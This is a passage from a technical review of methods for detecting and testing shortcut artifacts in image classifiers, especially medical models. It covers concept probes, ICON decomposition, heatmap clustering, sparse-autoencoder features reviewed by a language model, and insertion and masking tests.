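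Image classifiers probably have the same trait. Developers often start a medical model from a network trained on ImageNet, as Rane and colleagues did. Such a network already responds to printed text and everyday objects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

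An auditor can prevent the first kind of false alarm by choosing pictures so that the artifact is equally common in every diagnosis. In the ruler example, a probe that could detect only the diagnosis would then identify pictures with rulers no better than chance. Balancing the pictures this way is easy for one artifact but hard for thirty that correlate with each other and with the patients' age and sex.

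### Counting votes from several detectors

Another response is to run many detectors and trust only the shortcuts that several of them flag. *ShortKit-ML* contains more than 20 detectors, including linear probes, clustering and tests of whether a model performs equally well for different groups. On artificial data with no shortcut, requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree removed all false alarms, even though the 12 included the three that always flag a shortcut. But the rule missed the weakest planted signal, which only five detectors flagged.

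The toolkit's results on chest X-rays depend heavily on which detectors are counted. The probes found the patient's sex in most of the networks but never the patient's race, while other detectors flagged both. The researchers suggest that the networks encode race less linearly than sex, which may be right, but the evidence is thin. In three of the four networks tested on MIMIC-CXR, five detectors flagged race. Three of those always fire, and a fourth always fired on shortcut-free data with 512 dimensions, when at least one of these networks has more than that. Only one clustering method is left as evidence. The 13 benchmarked detectors use only a network's final list of numbers for each picture, so agreement among them doesn't establish that a classifier relies on the attribute.

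### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, handles correlated concepts by analysing them together. It divides the variance in a layer's activations across images into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome (the true diagnosis) and an unexplained share.

The auditor starts with two tables that have one row per picture. Table $H$ holds the activations, and table $C$ holds the concept labels and the outcome. After putting all columns on the same scale, ICON looks for a weighted mix of neurons and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

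$$\max_{p,\,q} \; \text{Cov}(Hp,\, Cq), \qquad \lVert p \rVert = \lVert q \rVert = 1.$$

This technique is called partial least squares. The mix of neurons, $z_1 = Hp$, is the first pattern. ICON then subtracts from each table the part that its own mix explains and repeats the search on the remainder. It stops when a new pair of mixes would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

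The second step divides each pattern among the concepts. ICON ranks them by the size of their weights in $q$ and adds them to a regression one at a time, largest first. Each concept receives credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts already in the regression. Its total importance in the layer is

$$\text{Imp}_k = \sum_i \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \Delta_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)},$$

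where $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the extra variance that concept $k$ explains in pattern $i$, and $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly each neuron follows that pattern. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so an auditor can compare them between layers.

Suppose one pattern makes up 30% of the variance in a clean model's layer. The diagnosis explains 80% of the pattern, and the artifact has a correlation of 0.9 with the diagnosis. By itself, the artifact would explain about 65% of the pattern ($0.9^2 \times 80\%$), which is 19% of the layer's variance. ICON enters the diagnosis first and attributes 24% of the layer's variance to it. If the artifact then explains only another 1% of the pattern, ICON attributes 0.3% of the layer's variance to the artifact.

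This ordering is a convention. When two concepts overlap, the data cannot show which one the shared part belongs to, and ICON assigns all of it to the concept with the larger weight. That reduces false alarms but could make ICON miss artifacts. If a model uses an artifact that nearly always accompanies melanoma in the auditing dataset, ICON may assign most of the artifact's credit to the diagnosis. Balancing the auditing dataset therefore helps with ICON too.

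### Tests on simulated pictures and skin lesions

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated pictures of simple shapes, where they could change one variable at a time and measure its true effect on each layer. They trained 90 small networks and defined 100 concepts, 15 of which influenced the pictures. Many of the other 85 were correlated with those 15. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 pictures.

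The error measure is, in effect, the share of importance that a method gives to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's grew by a fifth at most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs, whose scores are not meant to be shares of variance, but ICON also beat the four standard statistical measures in both hidden layers. Still, ICON misallocated about a fifth of the importance in the last hidden layer, so small differences between two concepts' scores mean little.

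In the melanoma experiment, ICON assigned the unseen timestamp an importance below 1% in the last two layers, and did the same for the microscope artifact in the clean model. A method that always returned zero would pass both tests, so the results for the models that had learned the shortcut matter just as much. Across the ten models trained with the artifact in 0% to 90% of melanomas, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose from about zero to 43% of everything the concepts and diagnoses explained.

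Rane and colleagues also measured reliance directly, as the accuracy each model lost when tested on pictures without the artifact. The loss grew from 0.2 percentage points for the model trained at the 10% level to 7.0 at the 90% level. ICON's score therefore indicates reasonably well which model relies more on the artifact, but not how large the harm is. The researchers audited all ten models on data where the correlation between artifact and melanoma was only 0.30, so the experiment doesn't show how often ICON would miss a real shortcut at 0.9.

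### Tests on brain scans

The brain-imaging models had no deliberately planted shortcut, so testing them is closer to a real audit. Both models used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Rane and colleagues supplied 30 concepts, such as sex, income, blood pressure and the position of the scanner table.

One network predicted whether people were binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, which had a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking in the data. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it did the same for body mass index, a history of addiction and binge drinking itself, so its results did not show whether the network was using a real sign of drinking in the brain. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so sex accounted for about two thirds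 of the advantage over guessing. The remaining third may come from a weak real signal or another cue, of which ICON had shown almost no trace.

The other network estimated a person's age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to true age and under 1% to a handful of other concepts, leaving 22% that no concept on the list accounted for. The probe ranked employment status first after age, followed by sex. A high rank for employment status is expected given the correlation problem, since retired people are older and anything that reveals age also reveals retirement.

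Two further checks favoured ICON. Rane and colleagues took each method's top five concepts besides age, eight in all, and removed the correlation with age for the six where they had enough suitable participants. The network's error didn't change significantly for any of them. The researchers also used a more sensitive statistical test to look for any link between the output and each concept beyond what age and the other seven explained. They found a link only for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three. Employment status, sex and income, which only the probe had ranked in its top five, showed no significant effect in either test where the researchers could run it.

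### Reading the unexplained share

A large unexplained share can signal a hidden shortcut, but Rane and colleagues point out that it may also mean the model encodes a listed concept in a non-linear way, which ICON, like probes and CAVs, cannot fully capture. The share may also include legitimate evidence missing from the list, such as the texture of a mole. In the melanoma models, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of both the clean model and the shortcut model trained at the 40% level. At the output, the shortcut model had the smaller share, about 42% compared with about 55% in the clean model.

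The share is most useful as a warning that if the listed concepts explain little of the output, low scores for all the listed artifacts are weak evidence that the model is sound. ICON does not show which concepts are missing, and it can only score artifacts that somebody has labelled in every auditing picture.

### Which method to use, and how many pictures it needs

| What the auditor wants to know | Method | Labelled pictures |
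|---|---|---|
| Does this layer carry any trace of the artifact? | Linear probe | A training set plus about 100 held out |
| Does moving towards the artifact raise a class's score? | TCAV, in several layers | 30 to 70 with the artifact, plus random pictures |
| Which of many overlapping cues best accounts for the output? | ICON | About 250 with every concept labelled, and more for rare artifacts |

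A probe is quick, and a poor result in every layer is evidence against a linear trace of the artifact, though it doesn't rule out a non-linear one. The figure of 100 is a rule of thumb. With 50 held-out pictures of each kind, a useless probe will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score well above 60% is unlikely to be luck.

TCAV suits an auditor who has one suspect artifact, few examples and the means to balance them across diagnoses. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 pictures for rulers, but their result was inconclusive because different layers gave conflicting answers, and more pictures might not have helped.

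ICON is the better choice when there are many suspected artifacts and they are correlated, as they nearly always are in hospital data. In the simulation, its error levelled off at about 250 pictures, while the closest competitor needed about 5,000 to do as well. But the simulated concepts were common, and many artifacts are rare. Only 184 of the 25,331 lesion pictures in the ISIC collection are labelled as containing a plaster, so a random sample of 250 would contain about two. The auditor would have to add more pictures with plasters, taking them from several diagnoses to avoid creating a new correlation.

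If the auditor can add the artifact convincingly to clean pictures, an insertion test is more direct than any of the three. Example pictures are most useful for cues that are hard to edit in or out, such as a scanner's signature.

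## Searching without a fixed list of artifacts

An auditor can search for artifacts that nobody has named or labelled by grouping the model's explanations or internal features, then working out what each group has in common. Until recently, people did the second step entirely by hand, but some researchers now use a language model for part of it.

### Grouping heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups pictures by their heatmaps, which show the parts of each picture that raised the model's score. If a model recognises most horses by their shape and some by a watermark, the heatmaps will fall into two groups, and those in the watermark group will all be bright in the same corner. The 2019 follow-up to the horse study introduced the method and used it on small datasets. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended it to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

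The auditor takes one class at a time and computes a heatmap for every picture in it. SpRAy links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. This gives a table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the similarity of heatmaps $i$ and $j$, or zero if they have no link. SpRAy then computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to its neighbours. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, exactly two eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. With a few stray links, the second is slightly above zero. The matching eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates that places it near the others in its group, and a standard clustering algorithm can then separate the groups.

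Looking through the groups for 1,000 classes would take far too long, so Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by a score,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C),$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is a set of different clusterings of the same heatmaps, and $R(C)$ is high when the groups in clustering $C$ are compact and far apart. A high $\tau$ means that the model recognises the class in clearly different ways, one of which may be a shortcut.

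They first tried this on handwritten digits, where they could plant the shortcut. They coloured a fifth of the pictures of one digit, trained a small network, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. Six of the networks had a high $\tau$, and for five of those, colouring every test picture cut accuracy to below 30%. The method clearly failed on one network, which tended to label coloured digits of all kinds as 8 even though its heatmaps showed no sign of this.

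Looking for unusual activations without using heatmaps may not work at all. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset, and an existing method for finding outliers among the activations did no better than chance at picking out the patched pictures. The same method worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other things that the researchers had falsely labelled "aeroplane". A patched aeroplane picture still shows an aeroplane, so its activations look much like those of other aeroplane pictures. The network may also have made little use of the patch.

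### The "carton" watermark

Anders and colleagues examined VGG-16 on ImageNet and found two watermarks in the class "carton", one with Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and one with Latin letters in the bottom right. Other groups revealed a watermark on garbage trucks and the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles.

When the researchers added the Chinese carton watermark to every test picture from 100 classes, accuracy fell clearly, and further training to ignore the characters restored some of it. The Latin carton watermark had only a weak effect. It appears in many classes, so it is little help in identifying any one of them, and cropping during training may often have removed it.

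Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, measured how the Chinese characters affect VGG-16's accuracy on "carton" and the four classes it tends to confuse with carton (crate, envelope, packet and safe). They added the characters to 25% of the pictures that did not show cartons, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. The five classes were of equal size, so this changed only a fifth of all the pictures, and accuracy on those fell by about 30 percentage points.

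They also compared SpRAy with their own method, which divides a layer's activations into a few sets of directions that contribute as much as possible to the score and draws a separate heatmap for each set. One of its four sets distinguished cartons with the characters from other cartons with an AUC of 0.909, while the best of four SpRAy groups reached 0.842. The comparison covers only one artifact, which the researchers already knew about, but separate heatmaps should help more when an artifact's position varies between images.

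A class with a low $\tau$ can still have an artifact. Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand, and found a few artifacts even among the lowest 20. Within the top 20, $\tau$ was good at ranking classes with a suspected artifact above those without, but in the other two sets it was no better than chance.

A high $\tau$ can also have a harmless cause. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with trunks but are not evidence of them. An auditor who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed this possible shortcut.

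### Grouping by neurons instead of pixels

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works best if the artifact stays in one place. Suppose each heatmap has only four squares, and a ruler lies in the first square of one picture and the second square of another. If the heatmaps are $(0.9, 0, 0, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.9, 0, 0.1)$, their cosine similarity is about 0.01, although the model used a ruler both times.

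*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) presents a workflow for medical models that also groups pictures by how much each neuron in a late layer contributed to the output. It keeps only each neuron's highest contribution anywhere in the picture, so position no longer matters. In the example, a ruler neuron would score 0.9 in both pictures and a mole neuron 0.1, so the similarity would be 1. Anders and colleagues had already run SpRAy on inner layers, but without discarding position this way.

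The difference showed up in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma in the ISIC pictures. The researchers had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma pictures. Heatmaps were enough to group these pictures because the circle is always in the same place. Pictures with rulers formed a group only when the researchers compared neurons.

The neurons' contributions form a table with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron. Grouping similar rows finds pictures that the model handles alike, and grouping similar columns finds neurons that it uses alike. A small set of neurons far from the others may represent an artifact. In the melanoma model, grouping the columns revealed one set of neurons for rulers and another for a bluish tint.

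No single version was best for every artifact. To test a chest X-ray model, the researchers had brightened some images of patients with enlarged hearts. The map of neurons did not clearly show this artifact, but grouping the X-rays did. For a model of digestive tract images, they had added a timestamp to images showing disease. The model used the timestamp so much that it did not stand out as unusual. A search for outliers can therefore miss the shortcuts that a model uses most. Pahde and colleagues suggest also describing the model's typical ways of reaching a diagnosis, where a dominant artifact should appear.

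Each artifact the researchers were looking for showed up in at least one version of the search. But they could tell when a version had failed because they had planted some of the artifacts and knew others from earlier studies. An auditor without that knowledge would have to run every version.

Once an artifact has been recognised in a group of pictures, the auditor can find more examples by fitting a CAV to the group and ranking the remaining pictures by how far their activations lie in that direction. The auditor then checks the top of the ranking by hand, corrects the labels and fits the CAV again. This process revealed rulers and pacemakers that the datasets' own labels had missed. The auditor can then add the artifact, with example pictures, to the query list for later audits.

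### Reading features with a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's activations into a long catalogue of features. For a list of activations $h$, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in a pattern that recurs across pictures. Other designs encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed $k$. The features have no names, so someone has to look at the pictures that activate each one and describe what they share.

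Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, gave this job to a language model in an experiment published in November 2026. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax in X-rays from CheXpert, using the well-known chest-drain shortcut. They chose 1,152 training images in which a drain predicted the label perfectly, while the test set had equal numbers of all four combinations:

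| Group | Training images | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 576 | 25 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 0 | 25 |
| Drain without pneumothorax | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 576 | 25 |

RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest X-rays, produced 768 numbers for each picture. The researchers left RAD-DINO unchanged and used a classifier that took a weighted sum of those numbers. After ordinary training, the classifier's worst-group accuracy, its lowest accuracy among the four test groups, was 33.3%, worse than guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 56.0% when trained on data balanced across the four groups.

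To look for the shortcut, the researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 features, 64 of them active at a time, on RAD-DINO's activations. They kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images, reviewed each feature separately. It received the five training X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active areas highlighted, but no drain labels or statistics. It returned a short description, a category and a score from 0 to 10.

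The researchers ran the review with two prompts. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With this prompt, 24 features scored at least 8 and fell into the category for drains and tubes. In the second, more general prompt, they asked whether the feature marked a cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax but could accompany it in a particular dataset. This time, 38 features scored at least 8, and 18 of them were also among the first prompt's 24. The 38 included features for drains, ECG leads near the shoulders, printed text along the top border and a black strip along the bottom edge.

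The researchers then used the chosen features to correct the classifier. They scored 600 X-rays by how strongly each one activated these features. Within each diagnosis, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 40%. The difference of averages between these two sets gave one direction, to which they added seven more that captured how the sets varied. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on these directions. If the classifier's weights are $w$, the simplest version adds

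$$\lambda (w \cdot v)^2$$

to the training objective for a direction $v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under several versions of the penalty, the corrected classifier matched or exceeded balanced training's 56.0% with either prompt. A direction computed from real drain labels closed most of the gap. The researchers had clearly found the drains through the features, because the eight directions from either prompt captured about 98% of the length of the labelled drain direction. Eight random directions in the 768-dimensional space would capture about 10%.

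### How much the researchers had supplied

Fel and colleagues call this search autonomous, but the prompts in their appendix only partly support that. The general prompt lists medical devices or hardware, image borders, and burned-in text or markers as examples of spurious cues, and it describes the real signs of pneumothorax, though it does not mention drains or tubes. The language model therefore had to recognise a drain in the highlighted area, but the prompt already listed medical devices as suspect. The ECG leads, borders and printed text that it reported also belong to categories in the prompt. The prompt thus served as a short list of broad categories to look for, although an auditor would have to supply far more for a word search.

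The experiment used drain labels in two other places. The 600 X-rays for computing the directions included 150 from each of the four groups, and assembling such a set requires knowing which patients had drains. The researchers also chose settings such as the number of directions by checking worst-group accuracy on a separate set of 100 patients, which again requires drain labels. An auditor looking for an unknown artifact would not have such labels. The language model found the drain features without them, but the experiment does not show that the correction would work as well without them.

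The perfect link between drains and disease made the search easier too, because it pushed drain features towards the top of the 12,288. With a weaker link, as in most hospital data, features for real signs of disease would compete with drain features for the 120 places. The language model had also probably learned from published research that drains are a common shortcut in pneumothorax models. That knowledge wouldn't help it find a new kind of artifact.

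The test set is also small. With 25 patients in a group, each patient accounts for four percentage points, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. The 56.0% figure has a margin of error of almost 20 points either way, and averaging over three training runs does not add any patients. The improvement over the ordinary classifier is fairly believable because both prompts and several penalties produced it. The evidence that the correction beat balanced training is much weaker. An accuracy of 56.0% is also close to guessing, so a classifier at that level would still be of little use in a clinic.

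### Do SAE features affect the output?

A feature with a convincing description may have little effect on what the model does. Sharma (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, using a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last block of layers and picked eight that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 places in the test pictures that activated it most.

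| Change | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Blurring the highlighted area and its surroundings | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random area of the same size | 4.5% |
| Switching off the feature everywhere in the picture | 0% |

The features therefore pointed to areas that mattered, though the comparison slightly favors them because a random area may contain more sky. Switching off a single feature hardly lowered the score for the correct aircraft, probably because other features carried similar information. An auditor who switches off a ruler feature and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores rulers. The features also did not fully match their names. The landing gear feature sometimes responded to engines, and all of its top 50 examples came from Boeing 737s.

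*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined a different failure, in which a feature points in the right direction but is never active when it should be. Bal used a small artificial model, not an image classifier, to know exactly which directions represented which inputs. For each of the 22 inputs the model represented well, Bal found the SAE feature whose direction matched best, presented that input alone and switched the feature off.

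In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were inert (never active when their input was present), compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately degraded SAE. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as having passed the usual test of a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only one of the 17 had. When he repeated the experiment under stricter computing settings, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the test, and 3 of them were inert. The well-trained SAE again had 2 inert features out of 22. In a check on GPT-2, a small language model, 7 of 83 concepts had a good match, and one of those 7 was inert. Among good matches, about one in six to one in eleven was inert, though all of these counts are small.

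The two inert matches in the well-trained SAE had similarities above 0.999. The artificial model stored pairs of inputs in opposite directions along one line, and the usual test ignores the sign. A single SAE feature therefore counted as a match for both inputs but was active for only one of them. This could mislead an auditor who compares a ruler CAV with the directions in an SAE. The Goodfire review avoided the problem by choosing features for their activity on real X-rays.

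### Are the features stable?

A useful feature should also stay active when a picture changes in ways that do not matter. The best recent evidence on this comes from language models. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fed GPT-2 pairs of texts with the same meaning but different wording, and measured how often a feature active for the first text stayed active for the second. They focused on rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

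| Features active at once ($k$) | Rare features that stayed active |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

These figures are averages over SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features, and the total number of features made little difference. Common features, active on at least half of the inputs, stayed active more than 95% of the time in the SAEs for which Huang and colleagues report them.

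The cause is the cut-off in TopK. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.0 for "rib", 3.1 for "plaster" and 3.0 for "shadow". The plaster feature is active, but a tiny change in the picture could raise "shadow" above it and switch the plaster feature off, even though the plaster is just as visible. Raising $k$ moves the cut-off down to where scores lie closer together. It also makes the SAE better at reproducing the activations, so an auditor who chooses an SAE for its accuracy may get less reliable rare features. Huang and colleagues recovered almost nine percentage points with a training objective that keeps the scores of such features above the closest competing scores.

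This could matter a lot for audits because artifacts are often rare, like the plasters in the ISIC pictures. Goodfire's SAE had 12,288 features with 64 active, within the range that Huang and colleagues tested. X-rays may behave differently from text, but an auditor can check by shifting or slightly brightening the same pictures and counting how often a suspect feature drops out.

### What people still have to review

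Someone has to decide whether a group of pictures or a feature represents an artifact, as with the unexpected components in SemanticLens. Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour may be medically valid but rare, and they recommend that model developers and medical experts judge it together. For example, the bluish tint in their melanoma model could come from a camera's colour balance or from the blue-white veil, a real sign of melanoma.

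A language model can do a first pass and list the features that look spurious. A radiologist who checks the list will probably notice any feature that doesn't belong there, but won't see a shortcut that the language model mistook for normal anatomy and left out. The radiologist should therefore look at the rejected features too. In the Goodfire experiment, that would have meant looking at 120 sets of five X-rays, which would take about two hours at a minute per set.

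Nobody could review the other 12,168 features in the same way, but an auditor can at least select features for review differently, for example by choosing those most active on the model's errors, and see whether new kinds of cue appear.

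## Testing whether the model relies on a found artifact

A component that matches "ruler" gives the auditor a hypothesis. The component may actually respond to hairs, or later layers may not use its output. A heatmap doesn't settle the question either. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag into pictures and compared models that relied on the tag with models that did not. They measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. In a dog breed task, heatmaps from the models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the heatmap method, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the other models. An auditor would probably have concluded that both groups relied on the tag.

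More reliable tests change the picture or the model and measure what happens to the predictions.

### Adding the artifact to clean pictures

An insertion test is the best place to start because it tests the whole model at once, including components that the search missed. Adebayo and colleagues express the result as a spurious score. For an artifact $c$ and a suspected label $j$, it is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

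where $f(x)$ is the label the model gives to a picture $x$ without the artifact, and $x + c$ is the same picture with the artifact added.

Suppose an auditor has 500 skin pictures without rulers, and the model calls 80 of them melanoma. Those 80 can't switch to melanoma, so the auditor leaves them out and adds a ruler to the other 420. If the model now calls 63 of those melanoma, the score is 63/420, or 0.15, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. This is above the 0.1 limit for a "normal" model and far below the 0.85 for a "spurious" one. A clinic would still want to know that adding a ruler changes about one in seven negative results to melanoma.

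The score covers only one label at a time. A plaster that makes the model predict "other" would score close to zero in this test, because the auditor was counting switches to melanoma. To detect that effect, the auditor has to add plasters to the 80 pictures that the model classifies as melanoma and count how many predictions switch to "other". The score also misses changes too small to flip a prediction, so recording the average change in the model's output helps.

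Pasting anything into a picture may change the prediction, so a plain grey strip of the same size and in the same place as the ruler is a useful control, similar to the random patches in the COVID-19 study. If the strip changes the prediction to melanoma for 21 of the 420 pictures, about a third of the ruler's apparent effect may not be due to the ruler itself.

The artifact also has to look real. Dreyer and colleagues took rulers and plasters from real test pictures. They fitted a CAV for the artifact, drew a heatmap of the area that activated it, and blurred the heatmap into a soft mask $M$ with values from 0 to 1. They then blended the picture with the artifact, $a$, into a clean picture $x$:

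$$x' = x \circ (1 - M) + a \circ M,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where $M$ is 1 the new picture shows the ruler, and where it is 0.5 it shows an even mix of the two. For red skin, they tinted the whole picture by mixing 70% of each pixel's colour with 30% of a pinkish red.

Each of these methods can mislead. A soft mask may copy some of the donor's skin along with the ruler, and the tint colours the mole as well as the skin around it. The auditor will miss a real shortcut if the model doesn't recognise an unconvincing ruler, and may report one that doesn't exist if the model reacts to a sharp edge or the ruler covers part of the mole. Photographing the same mole with and without ink, as in the surgical-marker study, avoids most of these problems but is rarely possible. Testing several versions of each artifact is also worthwhile, as the study of scale bars showed.

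### Testing several cues together

Some cues, such as a person pulling a cart, are hard to paste into a photograph. For the "Ox" class, Dreyer and colleagues instead used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained the suspected cues but were not meant to show an ox. They compared the ResNet's "Ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real ox photographs. A low AUC for separating the two sets is a warning, because it means many of the generated pictures score as high as real oxen.

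When the pictures contained only one cue (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC was above 0.98. When they contained all three, it fell to 0.91, and the model ranked "Ox" among its top five of 1,000 classes for more than half of the pictures. An auditor who tested the cues only one by one could easily have judged all three harmless.

The test also confirmed a prediction from the concept search, which had found palm-tree neurons in the ResNet but not in the VGG-16. When the generated scene had palm trees instead of savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than the VGG-16, which is better evidence for the search than the labels alone.

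An AUC of 0.98 against real oxen doesn't show that the model ignores palm trees, because a palm tree could raise the "Ox" score a great deal and still leave it below that of a real ox. A fairer comparison would use similar generated scenes without the palm tree. The generator may also have learned that carts go with oxen and added an ox to some pictures, so someone should check the pictures for oxen.

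Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since even ten cues form 45 pairs and 120 triples. An auditor could start with cues that occur together in the training data, because the model may have learned those together.

### Hiding part of the picture

The auditor can also remove an artifact from pictures that contain it, to test whether the model still performs well without it. This is a weaker test than insertion. It would have revealed little about Palepu and Beam's watermark-trained network, which did well on clean X-rays and failed only on those with misleading watermarks. Removal can also change other parts of the picture, as cropping may have done in the surgical-ink study.

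Another option is to hide the real evidence and check whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs), from full X-rays, from only the lungs, or from everything except the lungs. The outline of a blacked-out lung can itself reveal information, so they also made versions that hid or kept a whole rectangle around the lungs.

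Networks that never saw the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and between 0.70 and 0.77 for the other four. These results show that the X-rays contain useful cues outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary network uses them. To check whether it does, the researchers tested networks trained on full X-rays on masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs.

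Some of the cues outside the lungs could be real medical evidence. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are hidden, and an enlarged heart was one of the five conditions. Fluid can also show just beyond the mask. To check whether such signs were enough for a diagnosis, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The sample was small, and the resident found even some full X-rays difficult, but the result suggests that the networks were using something other than ordinary medical signs.

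The networks trained on images without the lungs also did poorly on X-rays from the NIH, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of the cues they had learned were probably specific to PadChest.

Black areas are unfamiliar to a network trained on full images, which could explain part of the poor performance on lungs alone. When the researchers gradually widened the visible area around the lungs, performance recovered only after they included much of the surroundings. The network might be relying on a shortcut near the lungs, or it may need a less abrupt edge around the visible area.

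### A glaucoma model that passed the masking test

Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on glaucoma, an eye disease. Doctors recognise it from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The 1,345 photographs came from three cameras. The researchers trained and tested each network on the same kind of picture.

| What the network saw | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full picture | 0.68 |
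| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The models work when the disc is visible and perform close to chance when it isn't, which is roughly what one would hope for from sound models.

Another test, however, suggested that the network trained on the disc alone was responding to the size of the visible area, which in its training pictures was the size of the disc. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma, and doctors look instead at how much of the disc its central hollow, the cup, takes up. The researchers enlarged the visible area in the pictures of one group, healthy or glaucoma, and left the other group unchanged. The smallest enlargement raised the network's AUC to 1.0, and it stayed there with larger ones.

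The researchers call this a possible shortcut, and it remains unproven. Enlarging the area also reveals tissue the network had never been shown, and the test doesn't show that natural differences in disc size affect the network given full pictures. But it does show that masking can only reveal shortcuts outside the masked area. Disc size is inside that area, so a heatmap centred on the disc would also have looked reassuring. Such a shortcut could matter in practice because disc size varies between populations.

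### Comparing groups with and without the artifact

Some cues, such as a scanner's signature, can't be pasted in or blacked out. If the auditor knows which pictures have the cue, the simplest test is to compare the model's accuracy across the four combinations of cue and label. For example, a model that uses rulers as a sign of melanoma should do worst on melanomas without rulers and on harmless moles with them.

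The groups may also differ in other ways. Patients with chest drains, for example, may differ from those without them in more than the drain. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, dealt with this by training a reference model on data in which the cue and the label were almost unrelated. They planted strong correlations between the two in the audited models' training data, then tested the reference and audited models on sets with equal numbers of all four combinations of cue and label. For each model, they calculated the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. They used ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

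| Task and correlated cue | Network | Gap, audited model (points) | Gap, reference model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion; patient's sex | ResNet | 41 | 12 |
| Effusion; patient's sex | Transformer | 37 | 10 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital | ResNet | 40 | 28 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital | Transformer | 32 | 11 |
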